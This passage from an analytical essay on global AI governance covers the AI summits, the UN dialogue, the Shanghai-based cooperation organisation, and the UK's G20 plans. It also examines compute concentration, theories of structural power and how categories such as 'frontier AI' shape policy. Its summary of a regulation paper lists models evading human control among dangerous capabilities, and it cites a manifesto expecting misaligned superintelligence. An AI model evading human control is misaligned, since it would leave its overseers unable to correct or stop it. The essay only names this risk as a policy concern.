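Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, examined what the extra participants could do. Before the New Delhi summit, the Indian government set up working groups and expert groups, and accredited events run by other organisations. Hickok and colleagues helped to organise one of these events, which drew more than 400 people. They still found almost no connection between the discussions among academics and civil society and the decisions that governments took. Civil society could not attend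 on the day of the prime minister's speech, when heads of state and company executives were present. "The contours of inclusion weren't negotiated; they were granted," they write. Hickok and colleagues campaign for more civil society influence, which may affect their judgement, but the Paris summit also restricted access to its main event, even though its steering committee included members from outside government.

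A summit's dates and room assignments matter as well. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, complained that the New Delhi summit coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away. She was speaking on the summit's only all-women panel, which the organisers had scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

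India gained influence by hosting. It put access to computing resources and "AI sovereignty", meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on, at the centre of the summit, and more than 90 countries signed the declaration. India has no leading AI developer, yet it changed what presidents and chief executives spent a week discussing, which is good evidence for the venue view.

Hosts' desire for famous guests limits their control of the agenda. The AI Now Institute notes that company chiefs attend the summits, turning them into media events, but ignore other international forums. A host that relies on chief executives for news coverage has good reason to avoid topics that would deter them from coming. According to Hickok and colleagues, the lasting image from New Delhi was of the prime minister holding hands with mostly American technology executives.

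The series still has no charter, secretariat or agreed way of choosing hosts. Participants learned only at New Delhi that Switzerland will host in Geneva in 2027. The United Arab Emirates says it will co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but nobody had confirmed this when Hickok and colleagues wrote in April 2026. This informality gives each new host a lot of freedom, which makes it easy to drop whatever the previous host started.

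### Testers, the UN and Shanghai

Several governments set up public institutes to test AI models after the Bletchley summit, and in November 2024 these institutes formed an international network. Its members came from Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, plus the EU's AI Office. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name. It cannot make rules, but it can influence them, since regulators tend to copy existing tests. China is not a member, and Velasco and colleagues warned that it and other outsiders might lose interest in taking part in the summits if these relied heavily on the network.

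The UN's process is open to every country. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the panel completed its assessment of AI's opportunities and risks in three months and presented it at the Dialogue in Geneva in July. El Salvador and Estonia, neither of which has a leading developer, chaired the Dialogue and published an 18-page summary on September 8. The next session is in New York on May 3 and 4, 2027, and its co-chairs are supposed to work towards common understandings. The Center on International Cooperation thinks that countries' equal standing gives the UN its legitimacy but also makes it hard for them to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator.

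A seat on such a body is useful even without a vote on binding rules. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports a speech at the Geneva session by Song Haitao, a member of the scientific panel who heads an AI institute in Shanghai. Song told delegates that developing countries lack the capacity to evaluate and audit AI and to set standards for it, and that China was helping them build that capacity through the UN. Both points may be right, but Song was also presenting one government's programme as the remedy for a problem that an expert panel had been asked to assess.

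China has also been building its own venue, the proposed World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report from the China-based World Internet Conference, argues for a system centred on the UN and lists WAICO among the contributions to it. Most of the report's contributors came from Chinese companies and institutes, though a Cambridge researcher co-led the work.

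In July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the organisation's founding agreement in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) describes China as the first of 38 founding members to ratify, which suggests that more countries had signed since July.

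Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, has examined the agreement's rules, under which it takes effect after only three ratifications. A Council of all the members makes the decisions, and at least two-thirds of the members must be present. It decides by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. With 29 members the quorum would be 20, and 14 votes would be enough if all 20 voted. (Magliveras says 13, but that is just under two-thirds.) Fewer than half of the members could therefore settle a disputed question.

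Magliveras also worries that, with three members, two could form a quorum and one could carry a decision. That could happen only if the other abstained, since one vote out of two falls short of the required two-thirds. The low threshold matters more for who makes the early choices. The Council will write its own rules of procedure, set each member's contribution, approve new members and decide whether to accept money from companies. Countries that ratify late may find that all of this has been settled and that China, which is the host and ratified first, took part in every decision.

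None of this gives the new organisation authority over developers. Its functions include matching supply with demand among members, training, and aligning governance rules and technical standards, all for civilian AI. At present a country loses nothing by staying out, so the organisation has no go-it-alone power. That could change if most of Asia and Africa adopted its standards and exporters elsewhere had to meet them.

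### The US–China channel and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI without other countries. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions, but it appeared in neither side's written statements. Other countries cannot add items to this agenda or even find out exactly what is on it. But the two governments' advantage comes from their size and their AI developers, so they would have it in any forum.

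Britain's plan is the clearest current attempt to gain influence through control of a venue. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, for 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced that Prime Minister Andy Burnham would put AI at the top of the agenda and seek a "Manchester Compact". Its four aims are that people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts can check on them, and that AI stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain's AI Security Institute is to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meets in Miami, so governments without a draft of their own will be commenting on Britain's.

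The G20 presidency has real privileges. President Trump, whose country holds it in 2026, announced in November 2025 that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the Miami summit. Britain presents itself more modestly as an "honest broker", a phrase that Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, takes from a Politico report. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), also drawing on Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and very tight deadlines among the obstacles.

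According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the British government wants international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, although Parliament is pressing for stronger oversight. The G20 works by consensus, so a drawback of the plan is that the timing of Britain's own legislation now depends partly on the United States and China.

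### Who gains from a new forum, and who can ignore it

Middle powers have gained a good deal from new forums, so control of venues does not always help the strong. India set the topics for a summit that both the United States and China attended, and Estonia, with about 1.4 million people, helped write the text that the next UN session will start from. Kenya joined the network of testing institutes and also signed the Shanghai agreement, so it can learn from both groups and perhaps play them off against each other. Countries like these could never threaten a frontier developer with the loss of an important market.

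These gains have mostly been in which subjects are discussed and what the texts say. The AI Now Institute points out that India wants to lead developing countries on AI while still depending on the large technology companies for infrastructure. Alanoca and Okolo doubt the "middle powers" slogan for a similar reason, since hosting a conference does not make a government sovereign if it runs critical services on closed systems it cannot audit.

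The more serious objection is that strong states can leave a venue or ignore it. In 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration, as did Britain, which had started the summit series. The US signed in New Delhi a year later. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of the scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The panel went ahead, but it cannot bind anyone, and American developers carried on as before. Magliveras adds that the UN's initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody there is discussing a treaty.

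A defender of the venue view could answer that a country that leaves or stays out of a venue has no influence over the draft, and that its companies may have to meet the resulting standards abroad anyway. This is a fair answer where companies must follow the rules to sell in a market, as with the EU's AI Act. It is much weaker for a declaration that companies can disregard without losing customers.

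### What would count against the view

The summits offer a rough test, because the hosts changed while the leading developers stayed largely the same. If venues decide outcomes, different hosts should have produced different results. The topics changed a lot, from catastrophic risks at Bletchley to access and development in New Delhi, but the obligations hardly did, since every summit ended in voluntary commitments with no formal system for checking on them. This suggests that a host has considerable control over what people discuss but little over what developers must do.

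A reasonable objection to this test is that comparing declarations misses other effects of the summits. Velasco and colleagues credit the summits with strengthening safety teams inside the companies and helping to bring about the first national safety institutes. Their memo draws on a workshop with summit organisers, so it is not an outside evaluation. But if the institutes would not have existed without Bletchley, a British decision about a guest list and an agenda has had lasting effects on how companies test their models. To establish that, one would have to know whether the US and British governments would have set up testing bodies anyway.

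The Manchester Compact should be more informative, because Britain has said in advance what it wants. If the G20 adopts independent checks on developers in a form close to the British draft, despite initial US reservations, that would be strong support for the venue view, provided Britain had not won the agreement through concessions on trade or defence. If the final text drops the checks because one large member objects, or if the G20 adopts them but developers whose governments don't enforce them change nothing, then control of the venue will have decided very little.

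## The view that owners of compute, capital and talent decide

On this view, the owners of compute, capital and talent hold the deciding power because governments, start-ups and researchers need what they have and take care not to upset them. A summit host can put testing on the agenda and a government can order a company to switch off a model, but neither can easily train one. Training takes chips, data centres, capital and skilled researchers, and a few companies own much of the equipment and employ many of the researchers.

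The owners may influence other people's decisions without asking for anything. A minister who hopes for a new data centre may drop a plan to tax data centres before any company objects. A start-up that builds its product on another company's model may stay out of that company's markets. Universities accept cloud credits for computing they could not otherwise afford. In *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications*, Marciniak (2026) warns that dependence on a few providers may steer research towards topics that suit the providers' platforms. Marciniak reviews existing work and does not measure how often this happens.

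### How dependence becomes influence

The usual explanation starts from what each side would lose if the relationship ended. Suppose a start-up rents chips from a cloud company. The contract is worth $10 million a year to the start-up, and its best alternative, a smaller provider with older chips, is worth $3 million.

Most the start-up will put up with = 10 − 3 = $7 million a year

Suppose a contract with a cloud company is worth $10 million to a start-up. The company can impose conditions that cost the start-up up to the difference between that value and the value of its best alternative, or the start-up may give up something of similar value to avoid annoying the company. If a second provider offers a contract worth $9 million, the limit falls to $1 million, although the first company is as rich as before and owns as many chips. An owner's wealth therefore matters less than the start-up's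 lack of a good alternative, and concentration matters because it removes alternatives.

Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when a service is important, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque and nobody can effectively review them. A developer whose only practical cloud provider suspends its account without explanation or appeal is in this position, but an office that dislikes the price of its chatbot subscription is not.

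Companies and governments can each change the other's alternatives. *Structuring Power* (Farrell and Newman, 2015) describes two ways to do this, by extending one's own jurisdiction or by reshaping the rules of other jurisdictions. The EU's AI Act is an example of the first, since a developer cannot escape it by moving its headquarters and would have to give up its European customers.

### Four ideas that share a name

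Writers on AI often call this kind of influence structural power. *Structural power* (Guzzini, 1993) found the term already overloaded, with people using it for indirect power through institutions, for unintended effects and for impersonal forces. In work on AI it can refer to at least four ideas, which differ on who holds the power.

Barnett and Duvall mean the relation between two positions that exist only through each other, such as master and slave.

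In *States and Markets* (1988), Susan Strange used "structural power" to mean the power to shape the conditions under which others have to operate. She named four sources: control over security, production, credit and knowledge. Gwynn explains in *Susan Strange* that Strange was answering scholars who believed the United States had lost its dominance. She thought they were looking at the wrong kind of power, and that the US government and the corporations dependent on it still had structural power.

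Strange did not think that structural power belonged only to states, which makes her work attractive to people who study technology companies. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* finds it in control over finance, supply chains, standards and cloud platforms, as well as in ownership of models and data. Haggart and Germain (2025), who want to revive Strange's approach, concede in *Strangely inspired* that she never defined a "structure" and report a critic's complaint that her benchmarks lack precision. Without precise benchmarks, almost any large company could count as having structural power.

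Charles Lindblom's *Politics and Markets* (1977) describes the "privileged position of business". Governments need jobs and growth, but in a market economy companies decide whether to invest. Officials can forbid a company to do something much more easily than they can order it to build a factory. They therefore offer subsidies, tax relief and protection from risk, and consider how investors will react before they make a rule. A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books noted that companies do not always get the concessions they want, but that governments cannot radically displease them if the economy is to function. Most of the legal instruments governments can use against AI developers are also better suited to forbidding actions than to ordering them.

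Blokland's *Politics is no Match for Business* applies Lindblom's argument to Tesla's car factory in the German state of Brandenburg. Other states wanted the factory too, and Brandenburg's plans included clearing a 300-hectare forest and moving a railway station two kilometres. But Tesla did not get everything it wanted. It had planned to start production in July 2021, but the factory opened only in March 2022, after a long wait for environmental permits.

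Lindblom's followers had trouble explaining such setbacks. *Structural power and political science in the post-crisis era* (Culpepper 2015) points out that business often loses political battles, and proposes treating companies and states as dependent on each other. *Structural Power and Contemporary Politics* (Culpepper 2016) uses banks as an example. Countries with larger financial sectors spent a larger share of their economic output on bailouts because they could not let the banks fail. But the largest banks in the American market make most of their money there, so they depend on American regulators to leave them alone.

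"Weaponised interdependence", which Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described in a 2019 article, is a power that states hold. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can spy on the traffic or cut others off from the network. For example, SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, disconnected Iranian banks in 2012 to comply with EU sanctions. The EU made the decision, and SWIFT lost customers by complying.

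*AI, Global Governance, and Digital Sovereignty* classes both American controls on chip exports and large technology companies' concentration of computing resources as structural power. The concentration supports the view that owners decide, but the export controls count against it, because Washington restricts the chipmaker's choice of customers and uses the chipmaker's position for its own purposes.

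### Dependence on suppliers is a different kind of power

Barnett and Duvall discuss dependence on suppliers under institutional power, not structural power. There they mention Albert Hirschman's argument that markets can leave the weaker side with few choices, and Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye's work on interdependence between countries. They add in a note that parts of Hirschman's argument concern one country's direct dependence on another and so belong under compulsory power. They also discuss Strange's argument about the United States under institutional power, although in a note in the section on structural power they mention her use of the term.

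This fits their two dimensions. A country that depends on another's market already exists and has its own interests, and the dependence limits what it can do. Structural power, by contrast, gives the parties their capacities and interests.

Most claims about compute are about dependence. A writer who calls the concentration of compute "structural power" and cites Barnett and Duvall is therefore making a stronger claim, perhaps without meaning to. The difference affects which remedies would work. A second cloud company or a public data centre would help a start-up that depends on one cloud company. But a researcher who leaves OpenAI for Google is still an employee, because a wider choice of employers improves the terms of employment without ending the relation between employer and employee.

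### Which AI relations pass Barnett and Duvall's test

No published work appears to have applied this test to AI companies, so the classifications below are open to argument.

The relation between employer and researcher is a case of capital and labour, and so counts as structural power. A person can do research alone, but the positions of employer and employee exist only in relation to each other. The employer normally chooses the projects, owns the results and decides when to release them. The relation may also affect what researchers want, the other effect that Barnett and Duvall describe. A researcher paid partly in shares gains when the company grows, and may come to think that releasing models quickly is good for everyone.

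Researchers at frontier developers, however, have unusually strong bargaining power for employees. When OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. So OpenAI did not own its talent the way a company owns chips. But the staff could make the threat only because another large company had offered to employ them, and many were also protecting the value of shares they expected to sell. People who label training data for contractors in countries such as Kenya have far less bargaining power.

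The relation between a cloud landlord and a tenant developer is harder to classify. The test for structural power should be whether each side gets its capacities from the relation. It isn't enough that the two roles require each other, because buyer and seller do too, and every sale would then involve structural power. The developer often does get its capacities from the relation, because a young company cannot train a frontier model without rented chips. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google had large cloud businesses before they had any frontier developers as tenants. Since the relation shapes only one of the parties in this way, structural leverage describes it better. If the landlord cuts off the service, that is compulsory power.

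Newer companies that build data centres mostly for AI developers come closer to passing, because neither they nor their tenants could do their present business without the other. But a company with one or two large tenants is in a weak position, so it isn't clear which side has the advantage.

Countries might pass the test too. Barnett and Duvall mention theorists who think the world economy creates a rich core and a poor periphery, each defined by its relation to the other. This would apply to AI only if the American lead required other countries to stay behind. American developers do rely on foreign labour and materials, but also on chip factories in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, and neither country is poor or peripheral.

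### Why few companies train frontier models

The economic argument begins with the cost of training, which a developer has to pay before it has served anyone. If *F* is the training cost, *q* the number of customers and *c* the yearly cost of serving one customer, then in a model's first year

average cost per customer = *F*/*q* + *c*

Suppose that training costs $2 billion and serving each customer costs $50 (the numbers here and below are invented). A developer with 10 million customers has an average cost of $200 + $50 = $250 per customer. A developer with 100 million has an average cost of $20 + $50 = $70. Because of this economy of scale, the larger developer can profitably charge $100, while the smaller one would lose $150 on every customer at that price.

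AI development also has economies of scope, meaning that making several products together costs less than making them separately. Suppose a model for writing code costs $600 million to train, a model for legal work costs $500 million, and a general model that does both equally well costs $800 million. The developer of the general model spends $300 million less than the two specialists combined, and it can add translation or customer service at little extra cost.

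A larger market may not have room for more AI developers, because developers compete by making better models and a larger market makes it worth spending more on them. Suppose that customers together pay $20 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, that developers share this money equally, and that each has to spend $2 billion a year on training. Then at most 10 developers can cover their costs. If the $20 billion grows to $100 billion, there is room for 50 developers at the same training cost, but only 5 if each has to spend $20 billion a year to keep up. The economist John Sutton developed this argument in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), using food and drink industries in which firms compete through advertising, and took up research-intensive industries in a later book.

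Marciniak adds reasons why the leaders tend to stay ahead. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract customers, and the customers' payments finance the next generation. A company that also owns office software or a search engine can offer its model to people who already use those products, and learn from how they use it. Customers who have adapted their data, security procedures and staff training to one company's products may find it expensive to leave. Marciniak also warns against judging competition by the number of models on sale, since rival models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier.

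This argument predicts a small number of frontier developers, but not which ones, and it does not predict a monopoly. A tenant looking for an alternative may be much better off with five owners than with two.

### Open-weight models, falling prices and rival owners

The case against the owners' power rests largely on open-weight models. Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone with suitable computers can run and modify them. A developer cannot take back or alter copies that others have downloaded. A ministry that runs such a model on its own machines need not worry that the developer will withdraw it, as Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 from its customers in June 2026.

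In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at mathematics and coding. Nvidia's shares fell by 17% in one day, partly because investors wondered whether developers would need fewer chips than expected. DeepSeek estimated that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. This estimate excluded earlier research and experiments, and the hedge fund behind DeepSeek had bought thousands of chips years before. Catching up was therefore cheaper than many people had thought, but still cost far more than most universities could afford.

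Users of open weights also remain dependent in some ways. They need chips to run the model, and they need the developer to keep publishing if they want a better one later. The developer can restrict use through the licence too. Meta's Llama licences require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, which mainly affects Meta's largest rivals.

Falling prices help some users more than others. Stanford University's *AI Index* for 2025 found that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, which powered the first version of ChatGPT, fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024. Marciniak cites the same index to show that the leading models are meanwhile getting more expensive to train. A start-up that sorts invoices can use an older model and switch suppliers easily. A defence ministry that expects its adversaries to have the best hacking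 tools will want the newest model, and has few companies to buy it from.

The owners also compete with one another. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft for its cloud computing but has since made agreements with Oracle, Amazon and Google, one of its main competitors. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, so they depend less on Nvidia. The Pentagon could plan to replace Claude within six months only because other developers had models to offer.

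This rivalry protects customers better than it protects governments. Companies that compete for the same tenants may all want cheap electricity, quick permits and light regulation, and a government that refuses may lose the investment to another country. Marciniak similarly argues that the few large buyers of data centres can affect how a region plans its electricity supply while remaining free to build elsewhere.

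### What would count against the view

If people give way before anyone asks them to, there may be no conflict to observe, and supporters of this view could treat every relationship without conflict as evidence for it. To test the view, a researcher has to find cases where people's dependence on the owners changed and see whether their behaviour changed too. For instance, if a university received its own publicly funded computers, the researcher could compare the topics of its AI projects before and after, and do the same for similar universities that still relied on cloud credits. If the university's topics stayed much the same, the cloud companies had probably not been steering them.

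According to Marciniak, Ireland's energy regulator adopted a new policy on connecting data centres to the grid, and Ohio introduced special tariffs intended to make large users bear more of the risk of building infrastructure for them. In Chile, an environmental court required the assessment of a data centre project in Cerrillos, near the centre of Santiago, to include the effects of climate change. These cases are evidence that governments sometimes risk displeasing investors. They are weaker evidence about frontier AI itself, because the rules concern electricity and water and leave companies free to decide what to train. The evidence would also be weaker if the companies moved their projects and officials then relaxed the rules to get them back.

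Dependence also needs to be separated from lobbying. *Structural power in comparative political economy* (Fairfield, 2015) recommends assessing structural power together with instrumental power, which means deliberate political action such as lobbying and campaign donations. If developers get favourable rules only where they have lobbied hard, dependence alone was not enough. But lobbying may work better when officials fear losing an investment, so the most useful comparison would be between companies that lobby equally hard but invest very different amounts. If they are equally successful, the investment probably made little difference.

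The economic argument can fail separately. It would be much harder to attribute political outcomes to the power of a few owners if the number of frontier developers grew while training costs kept rising, or if open-weight models caught up with the best closed ones and stayed level with them.

The view would also be hard to defend if owners repeatedly obeyed costly orders despite holding something the government badly needed. Anthropic owned Fable 5 and still switched it off for every customer after the Commerce Department's order. This is one case against the view, though a weak one if the company obeyed only because it expected to get the order lifted through negotiation.

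## The view that defining the problem decides

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of its model Fable 5, officials appear to have treated access to an AI model as an export of dangerous technology. They could have treated it as a consumer service, a publication or a replacement for office workers, and then different laws and experts would have seemed relevant. On the last of the four views, the deciding power lies in settling what kind of thing AI is and what is wrong with it. People usually settle this before governments, companies or summit delegations start to bargain.

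*Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) contains a strong version of this view, which is that whoever defines harm, risk and acceptability in effect sets the limits of legitimate debate. In Barnett and Duvall's account of productive power, nobody has that much control, because shared categories belong to no one and the people who benefit from them learned to think in them like everyone else.

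### How a category can decide

Leach borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. In the 1950s, researchers at the University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that suited large farms. The industry lost an estimated 32,000 jobs, and an organisation representing farm workers sued university officials for spending tax money on a machine that helped a few private interests. Many people dismissed the workers as opponents of technology and progress. Because the debate was about progress, the question of who had gained and who had lost hardly came up, and nobody had to show that the workers were wrong about it.

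Categories also create roles for people. Barnett and Duvall describe the human rights regime as a world of victims, monitors, violators and prosecutors. A person beaten by the police can do things as a "victim" that he could not do as an unlucky man with a grievance, such as bring a complaint to an international body. In AI, a frontier developer's staff may come to judge its models by the hazards that evaluators test for, and sincerely believe in the work.

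Spin is different because someone writes it and its listeners can reject it. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is an open example of choosing words for an audience. It compares six terms, including "frontier AI", "AGI" and "superintelligence", and recommends different ones for different contexts. A reader who adopts one of them has been persuaded, and Barnett and Duvall do not count free persuasion as power. The choice of term becomes productive power when people who never heard the argument for it organise their work around the term and no longer notice that they could have used another.

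Persuasion can turn into productive power over time. Leach cites the legal scholar Ari Waldman, who found that information industry executives described privacy as individual control over data at more than 15 hearings of one Senate committee between 2015 and 2020. If privacy means control, a company that collects a lot of data can claim to respect privacy as long as its users clicked "agree". The executives were using this definition to persuade senators, but a young lawyer who learns it at work may think it is what privacy means.

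### Safety, security and innovation

A frame describes an issue in a way that marks some problems, remedies and authorities as relevant and others as irrelevant. Three frames dominate arguments about frontier AI. In the **safety** frame, AI may cause severe harm through misuse, accident or loss of human control, even if its developer means well. In the **security** frame, the danger comes from adversaries who might obtain AI, attack it or use it first. In the **innovation** frame, the danger is that a country will fall behind or miss the benefits of AI, often because of the country's own rules.

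The table compares these with three rival frames. No single source presents them this way, and the entries simplify what people in each camp believe.

| Frame | Main danger | Natural expert | Natural remedy | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Safety** | Severe harm from misuse, accident or loss of control | Researchers who build and test models | Testing and safeguards before release | A technical regulator, working with developers |
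| **Security** | Hostile states, criminals and unreliable suppliers | Intelligence, military and cybersecurity officials | Export controls, secrecy and vetting | Defence and intelligence agencies |
| **Innovation** | Falling behind and losing the benefits | Engineers, founders and investors | Fewer rules and more data centres | Companies, with help from economic ministries |
| **Rights** | Discrimination, surveillance and decisions nobody can challenge | Lawyers and the people affected | Bans, audits and rights of appeal | Courts and rights regulators |
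| **Development** | Exclusion from the benefits and dependence on foreign suppliers | Planners and users in poorer countries | Cheaper models, shared compute and training | Those countries' governments and the UN |
| **Labour** | Lost jobs, low pay and surveillance at work | Workers and unions | Bargaining and a share of the gains | Unions, employers and labour ministries |

Suppose a new model can find flaws in banks' software. A safety researcher will want to know whether the model refuses to help criminals, a security official will want to know whether a foreign government can get hold of it, and an investor will see a product that banks will buy. The people who now test banks' software for a living may wonder whether they will still have jobs, but someone who defines the issue in any of the first three ways has no reason to include them in discussions about the model.

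*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) provides evidence for these groupings by comparing three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects misaligned superintelligence to destroy humanity, calls for international action to halt or strictly control development. The investor Marc Andreessen thinks more technology can solve any material problem and treats regulators as obstacles. The Distributed AI Research Institute wants affected communities to be able to refuse harmful systems. The comparison covers only one text for each camp, and manifestos are more extreme than policy. For example, an official who talks about "safety" usually wants better testing and does not expect an apocalypse.

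Institutions also support the rival frames. MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from an Indian defence institute, describes a UNESCO recommendation that emphasises human rights and includes a chapter on gender, and an EU law that classifies AI by its effects on fundamental rights. India's 2018 strategy concentrated on healthcare, farming, education, cities and transport. The Paris summit produced a non-binding pledge on trustworthy AI in the world of work. But the rights and labour frames have had little place in the rules for the most capable models, which deal mostly with catastrophic harm.

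### Where "frontier AI" came from

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of responsible innovation, complained that the British government had let industry set the agenda for the Bletchley summit, and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher, replied that the first proper definition he could find was in a paper written mostly by people outside OpenAI. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) describes the search through news and academic databases that followed from their exchange.

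The phrase "frontier AI" is older than either of them had suggested. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported that China's science minister, Wan Gang, had promised work on "frontier AI-related science issues". The next month an American magazine wrote that China was leading in "frontier AI research such as deep learning". In 2019 Chinese researchers used the phrase in a paper on medicine. In all these cases "frontier" meant advanced, with no suggestion of catastrophe.

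*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the paper Ó hÉigeartaigh had in mind, changed this. It used "frontier" for the most capable foundation models, those that "could possess dangerous capabilities" serious enough to threaten the public. A foundation model is one trained on broad data that people can adapt to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out devastating cyberattacks and evading human control. It proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and enforcement that might include licences.

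Because this definition says "could", it covers models that have not been shown to be dangerous. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that existing models did not yet appear to have such capabilities, but that nobody could reliably predict which future model would. In their view, regulators should therefore assume that the next generation might qualify, and could begin with models trained using a very large amount of compute. This lets a government place duties on a company before anyone has found a danger in its model, which is reasonable if a danger might appear suddenly. It also means that only companies with a great deal of compute count as frontier developers, and they become the obvious ones to consult.

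The definition excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones. In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues mention a drug-discovery system that researchers had used to search for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. This was among the paper's best evidence that AI could already do something terrible, but the system was not frontier AI. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should cover such models.

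The category spread within weeks. On July 26, 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft announced the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. By September the British government had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and used a definition close to that of Anderljung and colleagues. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit introduction* acknowledged that its account of the frontier drew on definitions from civil society and companies.

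By October the British definition no longer mentioned danger. The UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI* defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the capabilities of today's most advanced ones. On that definition there is always a frontier, even if every model is harmless. A dangerous model also stops counting as frontier once its rivals overtake it, although it is no safer than before. The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* gives a third definition, which the Forum uses to decide on membership. A frontier model must outperform all other models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum made this broader than "state of the art" so that more companies could join.

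*A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) still found no agreed definition three years later. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, sets no compute threshold and leaves out military uses, though it recognises that they are an important part of AI safety. Researchers who adopt this scope can study the risks of frontier AI carefully without considering armed forces, which are among its most powerful customers.

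Critics also object to the frontier metaphor. Helfrich (2024), in *The harms of terminology*, argues that people should reject the term "frontier AI". Sanders and Schneier (2024), in *How the "Frontier" Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI*, point out that Americans used the idea of an empty frontier to justify taking land from the people who lived there. They think companies now treat the word as permission to break rules, for example by training models on copyrighted work and expecting the courts to catch up later.

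The metaphor can also support the opposite conclusion. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal argued for rules by comparing AI development to a gold rush in the Wild West, where there were few law enforcers to prevent crimes. Companies publish safety frameworks under the word "frontier", which Sanders and Schneier associate with lawlessness, so the word's definition probably matters more than the image.

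### "Systemic risk", "covered frontier model" and the "AI race"

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act sorted AI systems mostly by use, such as hiring or policing. This worked badly for a model that could do both. Lawmakers borrowed the phrase "systemic risk" from financial regulation, where it means the danger that one failure will spread through the whole system. The new category let them regulate a developer directly, before any customer had chosen a use for the model.

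A category that depends on a number can go out of date. LawAI's *Concepts in advanced AI governance* cites American export controls on "high-performance computers" in the 1990s. The first threshold was 195 million theoretical operations per second, and officials had to update it six times in a decade because ordinary computers kept getting faster. The EU's threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ operations in training, could also become outdated if it covers models that nobody considers dangerous or misses smaller models that developers have trained more efficiently.

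President Trump's June 2026 order defines "frontier" in security terms, since the head of the National Security Agency uses a classified test to choose the "covered frontier models". A European developer can estimate its own training compute and dispute the result, but an American developer cannot see all of the test. Outside researchers, who would be the natural experts if the problem were defined as one of safety, cannot check it either.

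The "AI race" is the least formal of these categories and may be the most influential. If AI development is a race, a country that slows down loses, so purely domestic limits seem to help its rivals. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) describes a shift in official language towards competition and speed. The Seoul summit added innovation to the agenda in 2024. At the Paris summit the next year, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. By then, Trump had replaced his predecessor's order on AI with one about "removing barriers to American leadership in AI".

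The Senate hearings that Leach studied show how widely people share such ideas. At the first hearing, Senator Cory Booker said that nobody could put the AI genie back in the bottle, and at the third, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told senators that it was already out. Leach presents this as an industry understanding that senators took up, but Booker cannot have got the phrase from Dally's later testimony. He may have heard it from other people in the industry, or the image may already have been common. A common image fits productive power better than it fits a story of companies persuading politicians.

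Very different governments make the same assumption. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a study in which policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Even critics of the AI race use its vocabulary. Sanders and Schneier warn against a Cold War story about competition with China, but they also write that European regulation "begins to look like unilateral disarmament" if the United States does not act.

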